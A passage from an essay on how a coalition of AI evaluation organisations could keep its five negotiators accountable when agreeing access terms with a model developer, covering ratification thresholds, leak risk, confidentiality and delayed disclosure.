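The drafting, election and vote add more than five weeks to the talks. That delay seems reasonable for a standard contract that may last for years, but it would make the procedure useless in an emergency. The rules should therefore let each organisation give emergency advice in its own name, but not offer anything on the coalition's behalf.

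A leak can be likely even when each reader is very unlikely to leak. If two people in each organisation read them, the fortnightly reports have 80 readers. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking something during the talks, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55%. If only the five negotiators knew, it would be about 5%. The reports should therefore contain nothing that would ruin the talks if a journalist printed it, which also makes them less informative.

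A high threshold for ratification gives power to whoever votes last. The deal had no votes to spare, so any of the 27 could have threatened to withdraw its support unless the negotiators got it something extra, such as earlier access than the others. A simple majority would have made such a threat much weaker, but it would also have let 21 organisations approve a deal that 19 rejected. Two thirds is a compromise between these problems, and the example doesn't show that it is the correct figure.

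The best-organised groups will also have more influence than their single vote gives them. An organisation with three policy staff can write the first draft of the mandate, comment on every report and phone undecided colleagues, while a group of four researchers may read the final text just before the vote and follow a trusted friend's suggestion. Climate observers have complained about this kind of inequality for years. The coalition could hire a neutral analyst to explain drafts to the smaller groups, but the large funder would probably be the one paying the analyst.

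### Confidentiality and reporting back

Secrecy is the hardest problem because it can make the other protections meaningless. Grant and Keohane say that all forms of accountability need information, and that market, peer and reputational accountability need it to be widely available. Colleagues elsewhere in the field can use the last two. If the 40 organisations don't know what the five negotiators conceded, they can still recall them, but only on the basis of rumours.

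Developers have good reasons to withhold some of the evidence that negotiators see, since it could help attackers or competitors. They have much weaker reasons to withhold the terms of an agreement, such as how long evaluators have access, who pays them, what the developer may redact and whether it can end the arrangement early. Other evaluators need to know these terms because the same terms may later apply to them.

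The five should therefore refuse any agreement that prevents them from publishing the final terms. They can keep offers confidential during the talks, because the developer may want to try out a concession without committing to it. They should then give the 40 the complete text before the vote.

Sometimes the terms make sense only to someone who has seen the evidence. Suppose the developer shows the five that its staff needed 40 working days to find a serious flaw in the last model. A colleague who knew this would probably consider 25 days inadequate, but the five can't tell anyone.

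One partial remedy is to let a few people besides the negotiators see the confidential evidence. One suggestion during the climate review was that observers send representatives into crowded meetings to report back to the rest, like the "press pool" of reporters at an event with too little space (UNFCCC). The 40 could choose two reviewers, at least one of them from an organisation sceptical of the deal, who would sign the same confidentiality agreement as the negotiators. The reviewers would tell the others only whether anything in the evidence makes these terms clearly inadequate. In this example, they would have to say yes. The 40 wouldn't learn why, but they could send the five back to ask for more time.

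The reviewers might come to share the negotiators' outlook, and the developer might refuse to admit them. In that case, the five negotiators could at least say how much their recommendation depends on things they can't disclose, as METR may do with redacted findings in its review of Anthropic. A recommendation they would make on the public evidence alone is much easier to trust than one that depends on information only they have seen.

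The five could also keep minutes and publish them a year later, once the model is out of date and the developer has fixed the flaws. That would be too late to change the deal, but negotiators who know that their colleagues will eventually read the minutes have a reason to behave well during the talks. Grant and Keohane think the prospect of later penalties can prevent abuses in this way. Delayed disclosure works only if the minutes are accurate and the negotiators still care what the field thinks of them a year later.

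If a developer insists on keeping even the terms secret, the 40 can't meaningfully ratify the deal. The five may still think it worth signing, and may be right. They should sign for their own organisations and tell anyone who asks that the other organisations have not approved it.
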